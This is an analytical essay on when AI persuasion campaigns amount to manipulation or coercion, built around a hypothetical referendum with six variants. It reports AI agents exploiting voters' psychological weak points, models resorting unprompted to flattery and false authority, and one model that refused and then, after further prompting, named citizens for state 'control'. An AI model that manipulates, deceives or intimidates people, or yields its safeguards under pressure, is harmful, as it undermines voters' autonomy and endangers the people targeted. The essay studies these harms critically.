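# When AI persuasion at scale becomes coercion

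## Influence, persuasion, manipulation and coercion

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think about public matters, or how they vote, by communicating with them. For most of history, a person had to write or speak every message. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce many of these messages. During the 2026 midterm elections in the United States, some campaigns used AI agents (language models that carry out a task largely by themselves) to text voters. CBS News reported in *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that these agents can hold thousands of conversations a day and that some try to change the voter's mind.

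When a foreign government runs a similar campaign, officials and scholars often describe it more harshly, as interference, attack or even war. Such language raises the question of whether sheer volume, precision or concealment can turn persuasion into coercion, which doesn't leave people free to choose, and whom the campaign would then coerce.

### Five terms

**Influence** is the widest of the five. It covers any action that changes what someone believes, wants or does, whether or not the person notices and whether or not anyone would mind. A cafeteria manager who puts fruit at eye level influences what customers eat.

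**Persuasion** is influence that works by offering reasons, evidence or appeals which the target can weigh. An employee who asks for a raise and lists what she did that year is persuading her employer. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), a review of research on language models, uses the word more broadly, for any influence that goes through a person's thinking and that the person could in principle resist. It therefore counts manipulation as a kind of persuasion. Other writers keep the word for open argument. This narrow sense is better for law and ethics, where the main difficulty is telling persuasion from manipulation. Research on AI persuasion mostly follows the broad sense, though, so a participant who changed her mind because of a good argument and one who fell for a trick both count as persuaded.

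**Deception** means intentionally causing a false belief, as when a seller winds back a car's odometer. The belief may be about the subject or the speaker. *Influence, War, and Ethics* (Cibralic, 2023) treats deception about each as a separate wrong, and also distinguishes hiding an identity from inventing one. Readers of an anonymous forum know that they can't see who is speaking, but a reader who mistakes a foreign official for a neighbour doesn't know that they have lost a clue to the speaker's bias and reliability.

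Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of deception either. One open question in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the debate (2008) is whether deception has to aim at a false belief, or whether keeping someone from a true one is enough. It is also controversial whether language models have intentions, so Jones and Bergen use "deception" even for misleading output that nobody planned. This problem is less pressing for a government campaign, because the officials who write the model's instructions do have intentions. If the model makes up a falsehood that no official wanted, that is an error rather than deception in the strict sense, but a voter who believes it is just as misinformed.

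**Manipulation** is influence that bypasses or subverts the target's judgement without threatening or forcing. In a guilt trip, for example, a father sighs that he will manage on his own, as always, until his daughter cancels her holiday. Of the five terms, this one has the most disputed definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main proposals into three groups, which define manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people, or putting pressure on them. Each seems to leave out clear cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, for instance, the guilt trip doesn't count, because the daughter knows what her father is doing. Many writers also treat deception as a form of manipulation, in which case the odometer example belongs under both headings. The contrast with coercion is easier to state. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a manipulator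 leaves the target's options unchanged and instead "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

**Coercion** means making someone act by force, or by a threat that leaves no acceptable alternative. The standard example is the robber's "Your money or your life". Kiener, in *Coercion*, an encyclopedia entry on the philosophical debate, distinguishes physical coercion, such as dragging someone or locking them up, from volitional coercion, where the victim acts to avoid a harm. Theorists disagree about what counts as volitional coercion, including whether an offer can coerce, whether a police officer's lawful "drop the gun or I will shoot" does, and whether a threat that the victim defies was coercion.

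In everyday speech, "coercion" is used much more broadly, even for peer pressure and advertising. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* stipulates a narrower meaning that excludes emotional manipulation and mere disapproval. The narrower meaning is more useful here. If "coercion" meant any strong influence that people would rather not be under, every effective AI campaign would be coercive, and calling a campaign coercive would add nothing to what we already knew about it.

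### Why the label matters

In liberal democracies, freedom of expression normally protects attempts to change people's minds, even one-sided and self-interested ones. Cibralic quotes Edward Bernays, an early theorist of public relations, who wrote in 1928 that "the privilege of attempting to sway public opinion is everyone's". Cibralic adds that liberal democracies extend this privilege, up to a point, to foreigners. The extent of the protection varies by country, and several democracies ban hate speech that others tolerate. But a government generally has to give a reason for silencing a persuader.

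Philosophers usually hold that coercion is wrong unless something justifies it, and that it reduces the coerced person's freedom and responsibility. Kiener explains that consent given under coercion is invalid. Similarly, a person whom someone else forces to damage property is normally less to blame for it, or not to blame at all. Some coercion is justified, and courts and police depend on it.

Between states, the label also affects how the victim may respond. International law prohibits a state from coercively interfering in matters that another state is entitled to decide freely. A state that suffers such interference may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise break its own obligations. If it suffers an armed attack, it may also use force in self-defence. This is why Cibralic resists calling influence campaigns "warfare" outside an armed conflict. Using the term justifies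 a warlike response without the argument that should come first, and institutions find it hard to drop a category once they have adopted it. The term also makes the separate activities of state broadcasters, internet trolls and conspiracy theorists look like a single enemy plan, which may not exist.

Similar caution applies to "coercion". A government that can call unwelcome foreign speech coercive has a pretext for suppressing it, and perhaps for retaliating. But if the definition is too narrow, a state could lose control of a major decision and have no legal response beyond a protest.

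The moral status of manipulation and deception is less settled, and showing that something is deceptive does not establish that it is wrong. Cibralic finds deception arguably justified in two cases. In the first, government employees join online groups of violent extremists under false identities and argue with them using only accurate information. In the second, American officials give Latin American news outlets true reports about Chinese activities but conceal the source, because the US government's record in the region would otherwise discredit the reports. Some readers will accept the first case but object to the second, even though the technique is nearly the same.

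### The voter and the state

A campaign aimed at an election has two possible victims, and either can suffer coercion without the other.

Suppose a factory owner tells his workers that he will dismiss anyone who votes to join a certain alliance. He is coercing them, though no other state is involved. Now suppose a neighbouring state privately threatens to cut off the country's gas in January unless the government cancels the vote, and the government gives in. The country has lost a decision that was its own to make, even though no voter was threatened, lied to or contacted at all.

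Voters and states decide differently. A voter has a mind that someone can frighten or fool. A state decides through procedures, such as a cabinet meeting, a vote in parliament or a referendum, so a separate account is needed of when someone has forced the outcome. International law starts with the subject of the decision. In its 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*, which Cibralic quotes, the International Court of Justice said that the matters each state may decide freely include its choice of political system and "the formulation of foreign policy". Lawyers call this area the reserved domain, and it clearly includes joining an alliance.

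Whether deception wrongs the reader is likewise a separate question from whether it wrongs a state. An American who poses online as a supporter of the opposing party deceives readers about who is speaking, and so does a Russian who poses as an American. Readers have much the same complaint in both cases. The question of a wrong to the United States arises only in the Russian's case, and only if the law treats the Russian's conduct as Russia's.

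In a referendum, wronging voters is easy to confuse with coercing the state, because the voters' choices become the state's decision. The claim that whoever wrongs enough voters has thereby coerced the state may be right, but it needs an argument. A voter who stays home because of a threat has been fully coerced, even if her vote would not have changed the result. And a campaign might change the result without coercing anyone, if it only convinced people.

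### What a language model adds

An influence operation is a coordinated campaign, often with hidden authorship, to change opinion or behaviour in a target population. Before language models, the labour required limited these campaigns. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 campaign on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. A language model loosens several limits. It produces text in many languages at very little cost, so an operator no longer needs a team of native speakers. It can hold a live conversation, asking a voter what worries her and answering her particular objection. It can also tailor what it writes to her, using her earlier replies or even her writing style, which a leaflet or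 a broadcast cannot do. And one operator can run many accounts at the same time, potentially thousands, each with its own persona, memory and tone.

Some influence operations already use AI. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who posed as Americans and as Chinese immigrants, and had ChatGPT write code to manage accounts on several platforms. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reports that leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese technology company, point to influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong that relied on generative AI. A podcast from Lawfare, a publication on national security law, describes the company's system as building psychological profiles and generating personas.

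In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) found no clear evidence that autonomous swarms of agents are running influence operations at scale, and they expect mixed teams of people and models to come before fully autonomous ones. DiResta (2026) notes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that it is also still unclear whether existing campaigns shift public opinion.

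### The referendum example

State B is about to hold a referendum on joining a military alliance, and State A wants it to stay out. Ten million people vote, and in the weeks before, State A's AI agents talk privately with two million of them. Because the conversations are private, no journalist or rival campaigner sees what the agents told any particular voter, so nobody can answer it.

Two million conversations is a generous assumption. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a test in which 8,253 people saw a paid advertisement on Meta's platforms inviting them to talk to a chatbot. This led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least two messages. At that rate, State A would have to show its advertisement to about 226 million people. It would do better to write to voters directly, as the American campaigns do.

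Suppose the alliance would have won by 52 percent to 48, a margin of 400,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides changes the margin by two, so slightly more than 200,000 switches would reverse the result. That is about one in ten of the people the agents talk to. If the agents only get alliance supporters to stay at home instead of switching sides, they need twice as many.

The example has six variants. Each later variant changes only one feature of variant 1, so readers can see what that feature contributes. A real operation would probably combine several of these changes.

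1. **Labelled and truthful.** Each agent begins by stating that it is an AI system working for the government of State A. Everything it asserts about the alliance is true, although it selects the facts that favour a No.
2. **Truthful under false identities.** The agents present the same facts, but the voter believes that she is chatting with a retired teacher from her own region.
3. **False claims.** The honest label returns. The agents now assert that membership would bring back conscription, and the officials who instructed them know that it would not.
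4. **Messages fitted to psychological weak points.** The agents keep to the truth but work from a profile of each voter. An anxious man gets messages about missile ranges late at night. A lonely one gets three weeks of friendly attention before the referendum comes up.
5. **A false voting date.** The agents tell supporters of the alliance that voting takes place on Monday, when the polls close on Sunday. They make no attempt to change anyone's opinion.
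6. **Threats against voters.** The agents warn supporters of the alliance that State A will publish their private messages, or have their relatives in State A dismissed from their jobs, unless they stay away from the polls.

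## How threats coerce

Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) is the starting point for nearly all later philosophical work on coercion. It lists the conditions under which one person has coerced another. We can apply them to Variant 6 of the referendum example, which includes threats against voters. Suppose an alliance supporter in State B has a brother who drives a bus in State A. An agent writes to her that her brother will lose his job if she goes to the polls.

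### Nozick's conditions

In the simplified version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, State A coerces this voter if and only if:

1. State A aims to keep her from voting.
2. State A communicates a claim to her.
3. The claim indicates that if she votes, State A will bring about something that makes voting less desirable to her than staying at home.
4. She finds the claim credible.
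5. She doesn't vote.
6. Part of her reason for not voting is to make it less likely that State A will do what it announced.

State A has to intend the result. If it were dismissing foreign drivers anyway, to save money, and she stayed at home out of a vague fear of making things worse, nobody would have coerced her. State A must also be the one that would cause the harm, which separates a threat from a warning. A neighbour who tells her that people with relatives in State A have been getting into trouble gives her a similar reason to stay at home, but the neighbour has no control over what happens to her brother.

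The threat must also be the reason the voter complies. If she stays at home because she has flu, State A hasn't coerced her, and if she votes anyway, it has only tried to. According to Kiener, most theorists agree with Nozick about this. Others object that success may depend on nothing more than the victim's mood that day, and they prefer to define coercion by what the coercer does. The disagreement affects how many people count as coerced in a mass campaign. If the agents threaten 100,000 supporters and 20,000 of them stay at home because of it, Nozick would count 20,000 as coerced, while his critics could count as many as 100,000.

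### Threats, offers and the baseline

Nozick's third condition also fits many ordinary offers. A travel agent who provides a holiday only if the customer pays makes keeping the money less attractive. Even "Your money or your life" could describe a drug company's terms for selling a life-saving medicine.

On the usual account, a threat proposes to make the recipient worse off than she would otherwise be, and an offer doesn't. Telling them apart therefore requires a baseline to compare the proposal with. A proposal has two "ifs", what happens if the recipient agrees and what happens if she refuses, and the one she likes less is compared with the baseline. The robber's victim would like it less if she kept her purse and got hurt. People don't normally get hurt for keeping their purses, so the robber is making a threat. The travel agent's customer would like it less if she paid nothing and got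 no holiday. That is her normal situation, so the travel agent is making an offer.

Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. He saw that the two can differ. In his best-known example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning. One day the owner proposes to skip the next beating if the slave performs a certain task. Compared with what usually happens, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets only the usual beating. But the slave is entitled not to be beaten, and compared with that, the proposal is a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describe Nozick's other example, in which a drug dealer tells a regular, addicted customer that he will stop selling to him unless the customer assaults someone. This is a threat compared with what usually happens,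 because the customer expects the drugs, but not compared with what he is entitled to, because he has no moral claim to them.

When the two baselines diverge, Nozick uses the one the recipient prefers. The slave would rather have the treatment he is owed, and the addict would rather have his usual supply, so both proposals are threats. Harry Frankfurt objected with the example of a merchant who raises his prices, which a university ethics handout on Frankfurt (2026) summarises. The merchant leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. Michael Gorr asked why the recipient's preferences should matter only when the baselines diverge. But if they always decided the matter, an employer who said he would dismiss workers for shirking would be making a coercive threat, since the workers would prefer to be paid for doing nothing.

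In a borderline case from the referendum, State A has for years given the voter a visa every summer so that she can visit her brother. It doesn't owe her one, because states may generally refuse visas to foreigners. Now an agent writes that she won't get a visa next summer if she votes. This is a threat if the baseline is what she expects, since she expects the visa, but it seems to be only an offer to continue a favour if the baseline is what State A owes her. Nozick would call it a threat, because he uses whichever baseline the person prefers, and she prefers the one in which she gets the visa.

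A defender of the moral baseline can reach the same verdict, but needs an extra step. Kiener describes theorists who also count a proposal as illegitimate when the act would be permissible by itself but has no proper connection to the demand. For example, someone may report a crime to the police, but may not use the prospect of reporting it to make the criminal enrol in a clinical trial. Similarly, State A may refuse visas, but may not make them depend on whether a foreigner votes in her own country. This seems right, but it means the moral test has to examine the link between penalty and demand as well as the penalty.

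### When a threat is strong enough

Some threats are too weak to coerce anyone. If the agent had threatened to unfollow the voter on social media, and she had stayed home to prevent that, most people would think she had never much wanted to vote.

Frankfurt argued in 1973 that a threat is coercive only if it creates a desire to escape the penalty so strong that it moves the victim to perform an act "whether he wants to perform it or considers that it would be reasonable". He was asking when coercion removes moral responsibility, and thought that it had to overpower the will to do so. But many victims still reason clearly. A man who weighs his wallet against his life and hands over the wallet has made a sensible decision, so by Frankfurt's standard the robber hasn't coerced him. Few philosophers have followed Frankfurt in requiring this much.

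Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) is based on how American courts handle contracts, plea bargains, blackmail and consent to searches. He proposes two tests. The first is whether the proposer, if refused, would leave the recipient worse off than she ought to be, typically by violating her rights. The second is whether she has any reasonable choice except to give in, which depends on the demand as well as the penalty. Someone threatened with a beating may have no reasonable choice but to sign a contract, but refusing is still a reasonable choice if the demand is to commit murder.

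Wertheimer's tests explain why coercion invalidates consent, but they make lawful coercion hard to describe, since a police officer who threatens to arrest a burglar isn't wronging him. Applying the tests also requires deciding what people owe one another, which is disputed. If a passer-by demands a fortune for an easy rescue, whether he is threatening the drowning swimmer depends on whether she already had a right to be rescued.

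In *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, Anderson (2010) criticizes Nozick and his successors for starting with how heavily a threat weighs on the victim and giving almost no attention to how the coercer became able to make it. For Anderson, coercion is the use of a large difference in power to constrain what someone else can do. The clearest examples of such power are the abilities to confine, injure or kill. Threatening to use it is one way to coerce, and locking someone up is another. On this view, a law against murder coerces even if the people who obey it would never have killed anyone and murderers ignore it.

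A robber with a toy gun seems to be a counterexample, since he coerces people without the power to carry out his threat. Anderson replies that the bluffer relies on what real gunmen have done to people who refused. He compares bluffing to free riding on a shared resource, which may collapse if too many people bluff and too few carry out their threats.

A language model makes it very easy to send threats, but it doesn't make all of them easier to carry out. Someone at the bus company still has to dismiss the driver. If State A threatened 100,000 people and then did nothing, voters would probably stop believing it before the next referendum. But if the threat is to publish private messages, software can carry it out too.

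### Could an argument coerce?

Now suppose that State A's agents make no threats, but argue so well that every voter they talk to changes her mind.

The best case for calling this coercion borrows from Frankfurt. If coercion depends on the victim being unable to resist, it shouldn't matter whether fear or something else moved her. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that if an overpowered will is enough for coercion, then irresistible offers coerce too, and it's hard to see why irresistible arguments would be an exception. State A would also have everything a coercer wants, since it would choose the outcome in advance and get it from everyone it approached.

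But the convinced voter can still do everything she could do before, with the same consequences. She can walk to the polling station on Sunday and vote for the alliance, and her brother will keep his job. She doesn't, because she no longer thinks joining is a good idea. If State A withdrew its threats on Saturday night, a frightened supporter could vote for the alliance, as she had wanted to all along, but nothing would change for the convinced voter because no threat was stopping her.

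Frankfurt's standard also supports the argument less than it first seems to. He describes a desire that moves people regardless of what they consider reasonable, whereas a good argument changes what they consider reasonable. People also accept irresistible arguments elsewhere. Nobody thinks Euclid coerces a student who follows his proof that there is no largest prime number, even though she can hardly go on believing that there is one.

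This reply applies only to messages that give the voter something to judge. If people gave in to a rhythm of late-night messages no matter what the messages said, the agents wouldn't be convincing them of anything. A success rate near 100 percent would be a reason to suspect this, especially if the agents did equally well when arguing for the alliance. Such a technique might be very wrong, but it wouldn't be a threat.

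### Intimidation with AI

Some real operations have used AI to help frighten people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes one of the best documented. OpenAI banned the ChatGPT account of a person linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Chinese Communist Party. Much of the evidence is therefore one insider's account, which may exaggerate the operations' success, though OpenAI's investigators matched parts of it to material online.

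According to this user, operators disguised themselves as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. A website published sensitive personal information about more than 20 dissidents to pressure them psychologically. Operators also spread a fake obituary and gravestone photographs of Jie Lijian, a living dissident. They used more than 50 fake accounts in a campaign against a pro-Taiwan account on X and sent its owner terrorist images by direct message. The user also described an arrest and interrogation inside China over a pro-Taiwan tweet, and explained how officers there might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord.

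AI's known role in this was mostly support. ChatGPT edited the reports, but refused to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The user also mentioned locally run models, including China's DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing content. Some complaints to platforms apparently included AI-generated screenshots as false evidence. OpenAI does not report that a model wrote or delivered the warning from the fake immigration officials. The operations also needed many people, about 300 in the user's province alone.

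The results were mixed. The user claimed that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up entirely, but OpenAI could not fully verify this. X had restricted the account of one target, Hui Bo, by late November 2025, but he and Li Ying, the dissident known as Teacher Li, still had active accounts. The user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments. These engagement figures are better evidence about the propaganda than about the intimidation, because a threat can work even if only its target sees it.

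Not all of these tactics are coercion in Nozick's sense. The fake officials implied a legal penalty for speaking out, so their warning comes close to his conditions and would meet them if the dissident fell silent because of it. A fake obituary makes no conditional threat unless the target understands that the harassment will end if he stops posting. Anderson's account explains the disguise well. The operators had little direct power over someone in the United States, so they claimed the authority of a government that had such power.

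Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mostly documents an earlier stage, in which officials or contractors look for people to pressure. In one case, Claude refused a request at first but, after further prompting, produced guidance that named ten private citizens in China for "control" through measures including coercive summonses. In another, a local state security bureau asked for the gathering point and route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. An operation aimed at Uyghurs in Syria singled out people who still had family in Xinjiang. Anthropic notes that using this leverage would require help from China's domestic security services. It describes recruiters offering money but doesn't report that they threatened anyone's family. Anthropic banned the accounts, but Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that the company has seen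 such users move to open-source models.

### The six variants

The threats in variant 6 clearly coerce the voters who give in to them. If the bus driver loses his job, he and his sister will be worse off than they expected and than they have a right to be. By giving in, she loses one vote among ten million, so hardly anyone would call her choice unreasonable. State A also has real power over people who work there. Only Frankfurt's standard leaves much doubt, since some voters would stay at home after calm reflection.

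The threat to publish private messages is slightly less straightforward on Anderson's account. If the messages reveal that a voter is gay, where this could endanger her, he would treat the blackmail much like the central cases of coercion. If they reveal her own wrongdoing, he thinks the case is different, because she herself gave the blackmailer power over her. Both threats probably meet Wertheimer's tests for coercion, as long as exposure would be bad enough.

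In variant 1, honestly labelled agents give true facts and normally don't coerce anyone. But a true statement can also be a threat. An agent that correctly says State A will stop gas deliveries if the alliance wins is delivering a threat from the government it works for. This threat does not fit Nozick's conditions for coercing an individual voter well, because the penalty depends on the national result and her staying at home barely changes the odds. Whether it coerces State B is a separate question.

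The false identities in variant 2 don't change the voter's options or their consequences. Neither does the lie about conscription in variant 3, though it may frighten her just as much as a threat would. The agents falsely warn her about what her own government will do; they don't say that State A will conscript anyone. The false warning may violate her autonomy, but it isn't coercion.

Variant 5 is harder to classify, because an alliance supporter who believes the false date and turns up on Monday has lost her chance to vote. State A has stopped her from doing what she wanted, and Anderson regards prevention as the main form of coercion. But he means a power that works whether or not the victim cooperates, like a locked door. The false date stops working as soon as she checks it, so fraud is a better name for it.

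The men in variant 4 face no penalty for voting as they like. Messages about missiles might leave the anxious man too panicked to vote for the alliance. That resembles the overpowered will that Frankfurt describes, but Frankfurt was describing the effect of a threat, and State A hasn't made one. If the agent hinted to the lonely man that it would stop writing to him unless he voted No, it would be making a proposal, and the baseline problem would return, because he has come to expect the messages but has no right to them. Without such a hint, any wrong in those three weeks of calculated friendliness must be something other than coercion.

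## How manipulation works without threats

The lonely man in variant 4 keeps all his options, but State A has spent three weeks shaping what he wants. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz holds that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation distorts how he chooses among them, including how he "forms preferences, or adopts goals". State A interferes with the options of the bus driver's sister, who knows what she wants, by making the consequences of choosing it too severe.

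Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) write in *Online Manipulation* that coercion depends on the victim thinking clearly, because someone who doesn't understand a threat has no motive to obey it. They say that people feel used when they are coerced and played when they are manipulated.

But "distorts" could describe almost anything that sways a decision, even good weather. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed more exact definitions, but each fits at least one case poorly.

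### Four definitions

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which changes what people believe, want or do in ways they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. They imagine a martini lover who knows she shouldn't drink. Some friends parade martinis in front of her. She can see what they are doing and take it into account, so if she drinks, the choice is hers. Other friends, who know she worries about her weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. The articles may all be accurate, and she stays sober, as she thought she should, but Susser and colleagues still conclude that these friends have manipulated her.

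People can avoid manipulation in this sense without knowing every cause of their decisions. A smoker who sees a diseased lung on a cigarette packet may know nothing about the psychology of disgust, but she correctly assumes that health officials want her to stop smoking. If the alcohol industry had bribed those officials, hoping that smokers would turn to drink, her assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden in the sense relevant to manipulation.

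Cases of open influence, like the father's guilt trip, are hard to fit into this definition. In an example from the philosopher Moti Gorin, a worker openly plies a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, with drinks so that she will relapse and miss a promotion. *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021) adds the example of a marketing expert who is about to turn 30 and sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is getting them, but they still make her wonder whether she should have children.

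Susser and colleagues reply that such people either can't resist, in which case someone has coerced them, or can resist and act on bad reasons. Calling the first case "coercion" stretches the word, since nobody has threatened the alcoholic. Klenk also points to an odd consequence of the definition. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, the salesman hasn't manipulated him, so whether a salesman manipulates a customer depends on how alert the customer is. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this. They compare manipulating to deceiving, which also requires success, and they use "manipulative practices" for strategies that one should expect to manipulate people, even if they fail on a particular customer.

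In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked a language model for advice while it pursued a harmful goal that it didn't disclose. Some of them used an interface that flagged the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives during the conversation. Their beliefs shifted 78 percent less towards the model's goal than those of people without it. Much of the manipulation's effect, though perhaps not all of it, therefore seems to depend on concealment. However, the interface also explained how each tactic might affect the user, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of exposing the tactics and incentives alone.

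*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) starts from the idea of leading someone astray. A manipulator tries to move one of three psychological "levers", a person's beliefs, desires or emotions, away from its ideal setting. Ideally, beliefs are true and people attend to the relevant ones. Desires match what a person thinks she has most reason to do. Emotions suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it. A manipulator might therefore lie, tempt someone who is fasting, or stir up anger at a friend who had to cancel a picnic, when disappointment would be fitting.

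The ideal setting is whatever the influencer thinks it is. Noggle models this on lying, since someone who asserts what he believes to be false is lying even if it turns out to be true. The same rule means that some emotional appeals aren't manipulative. A speaker isn't manipulating her listeners if she describes a famine vividly to make them feel as sad as she thinks it deserves.

But the rule also excludes sincere fanatics. By this standard, a racist who stirs up fears that he shares isn't manipulating anyone, because he is moving his listeners towards what he thinks is the right attitude. Noggle accepts this and faults the racist for something else. In the referendum, two officials of State A could send voters the same frightening message about war, and only the one who thought it exaggerated would be manipulating them. Nagging is another difficulty, because a teenager can nag without creating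 any false belief or misplaced emotion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle widened the account in 2025 to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including giving in against one's better judgement.

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2015) calls an influence manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice". This definition can cover the guilt trip, and it doesn't depend on anyone's sincerity. The word "sufficiently" is its weak point. Susser and colleagues discuss someone who tricks a kidnapper to free the victim. Most people would call the trick manipulative but justified. But if it was justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's judgement as much as it needed to, so under Sunstein's definition it wouldn't count as manipulation.

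*Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives a newer definition of manipulation as influence that doesn't "respect" people's capacity for reflection. This avoids the question of how much an influence must engage that capacity, but "respect" then has to be defined. Many harmless influences hardly engage reflection. For example, a man who wears his best suit on a first date hopes to make an impression that one evening's clothes can't justify, but few people would call him a manipulator.

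Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and he doesn't care whether his method shows her any reasons to do so. A meditation app's reminder is manipulative if the designers would have sent anything that kept people on the app, even when the break does the user good. It isn't manipulative if they chose it because it shows users why a break would do them good. This definition covers the guilt trip, the baby advertisements and the sincere official, who may believe that the alliance means war but would have used any message that worked.

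The drawback of Klenk's account is its breadth. Under it, a great many shopkeepers are manipulators, and so is a parent who distracts a toddler to get his coat on. Klenk accepts this and holds that manipulation is often permissible, so detecting it doesn't settle whether anyone did wrong. He also allows that coercion may be a form of manipulation with force added, which gives up Raz's sharp distinction between the two.

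Some philosophers have concluded that no definition of manipulation will fit every case. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, argues that for many purposes in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the specific feature that made people complain and asking whether that sort of influence is objectionable. In AI campaigns, that feature is often personalisation.

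### From data to message

To personalise its messages, a campaign first collects data. People supply some of it on purpose, in posts and purchases, and much of it without noticing, through how long they look at a page or which advertisements they click. Their friends supply more. In *Manipulation*, Sunstein describes how people who answered questions for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, also gave it access to data about what all their Facebook friends did online. A chatbot can collect data more simply, by asking for it. Jones and Bergen note that a language model can question users, store their answers, and hold back an argument until it has enough information to present it well.

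Next, software infers a trait, usually by comparing the person with many others. The trait may be lasting, such as anxiety, or only a mood. Susser and colleagues recount a 2017 newspaper report about a leaked Facebook document that described detecting when teenagers as young as 14 felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the feature was for targeting advertisements. Patterns across a whole population can reveal weaknesses that people don't know they have. They can also mislead, because a man who posts at three in the morning might be anxious or might work nights.

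The campaign then picks a message, a tone and a moment. It may have a theory about what moves anxious people, or it may test different versions on different groups and keep the most effective one without knowing why it works. Cambridge Analytica said it set out to target voters' "inner demons", though it remains unclear how well this worked. Whether tailored messages persuade better than untailored ones is an empirical question, separate from whether they are manipulative.

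None of these steps is sinister in itself. A canvasser takes all three when she sees cows in a field, concludes that their owner is a dairy farmer and talks to him about milk exports. Doctors and teachers also tailor what they say, as they should. But while the canvasser uses what she has inferred to find reasons that matter to the farmer, State A uses the anxious man's profile to find the hour when he weighs reasons badly.

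Uber provides a borderline case. When drivers tried to log off, the app might tell them that they were only $10 away from earning $330, an arbitrary figure. Susser and colleagues don't count this as manipulation, because drivers could see what Uber was doing and the message wasn't closely targeted. They would count it if Uber had secretly timed the messages to drivers' unpaid bills. That seems right, because Uber would be choosing the moment when a tired driver was least able to say no, even though an unpaid bill is a real reason to keep driving.

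A rough test is whether the sender could explain the tailoring without spoiling its effect. A canvasser could say "I mentioned milk because you keep cows" and still be persuasive. Saying "We are writing at one in the morning because you are anxious and tired" would probably end the conversation. The test isn't perfect, since the marketing expert understood the baby advertisements and they worked on her anyway, but a sender who would fail it has good reason to suspect that he is exploiting a weakness.

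### Manipulation without intention

Suppose officials in State A told the model to win No votes and stick to the truth, and it began messaging anxious men late at night, a tactic no official had thought of. This is plausible. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models instructed only to be persuasive used flattery, emotional appeals and false authority.

Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation requires an intention to hide the influence. On that view, if neither the model nor the officials had that intention, nobody manipulated the anxious man, although the effect on him was the same. The opposite view, that manipulation requires no intention, makes it hard to tell manipulation from accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes several positions in between. Some philosophers think that software can manipulate in a looser sense, or that its influence is only "manipulation-like".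 Others focus on the designer, who may have taken too little care to prevent such influence.

Jones and Bergen call a system strategically deceptive if it can give true answers but gives false ones when instructions or rewards favour them. This definition doesn't depend on what the model has in mind. Researchers could test for manipulation in a similar way, by checking whether a model sends late-night messages to anxious people when instructed to win votes but not when instructed to inform. If so, the messages aren't random errors, whatever the model intends.

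Klenk raised the possibility in 2021 that machines inevitably manipulate people because they don't understand what a reason is. That argument is much weaker now that language models can set out the considerations on both sides of a referendum in detail, whether or not they understand them as reasons. But a system that keeps whichever arguments win votes will still keep bad reasons as readily as good ones.

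The officials' intentions are probably enough to blame State A. They wanted No votes and didn't ask how the model got them, like a company that pays its sales staff on commission and never listens to their calls. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only the aim of getting someone to do what one wants and recklessness about the means, and Klenk would agree. On Noggle's 1996 account, the officials could say they never meant to lead anyone astray, but only until they read the transcripts and let the agents continue.

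The operator's intentions are less useful for identifying manipulation when no operator is trying to sway the vote. Smith and colleagues note that training a model on users' preferences can inadvertently reward answers that agree with the user. A voter who consults such a chatbot might become more confident in what she already believed. Because nobody planned that effect, "manipulation-like" may be the strongest description that fits.

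### Variants 2 to 5

The false identities in variant 2 resemble the bribed officials behind the cigarette packet. Every fact is true, but the voter thinks a retired teacher is sharing them, and she would weigh them differently if she knew State A had selected them. All four definitions can count this as manipulation. On Klenk's definition, the fault lies in the persona and not necessarily in the facts. State A chose a teacher because people trust teachers, but hearing the facts from a teacher is no reason to vote No.

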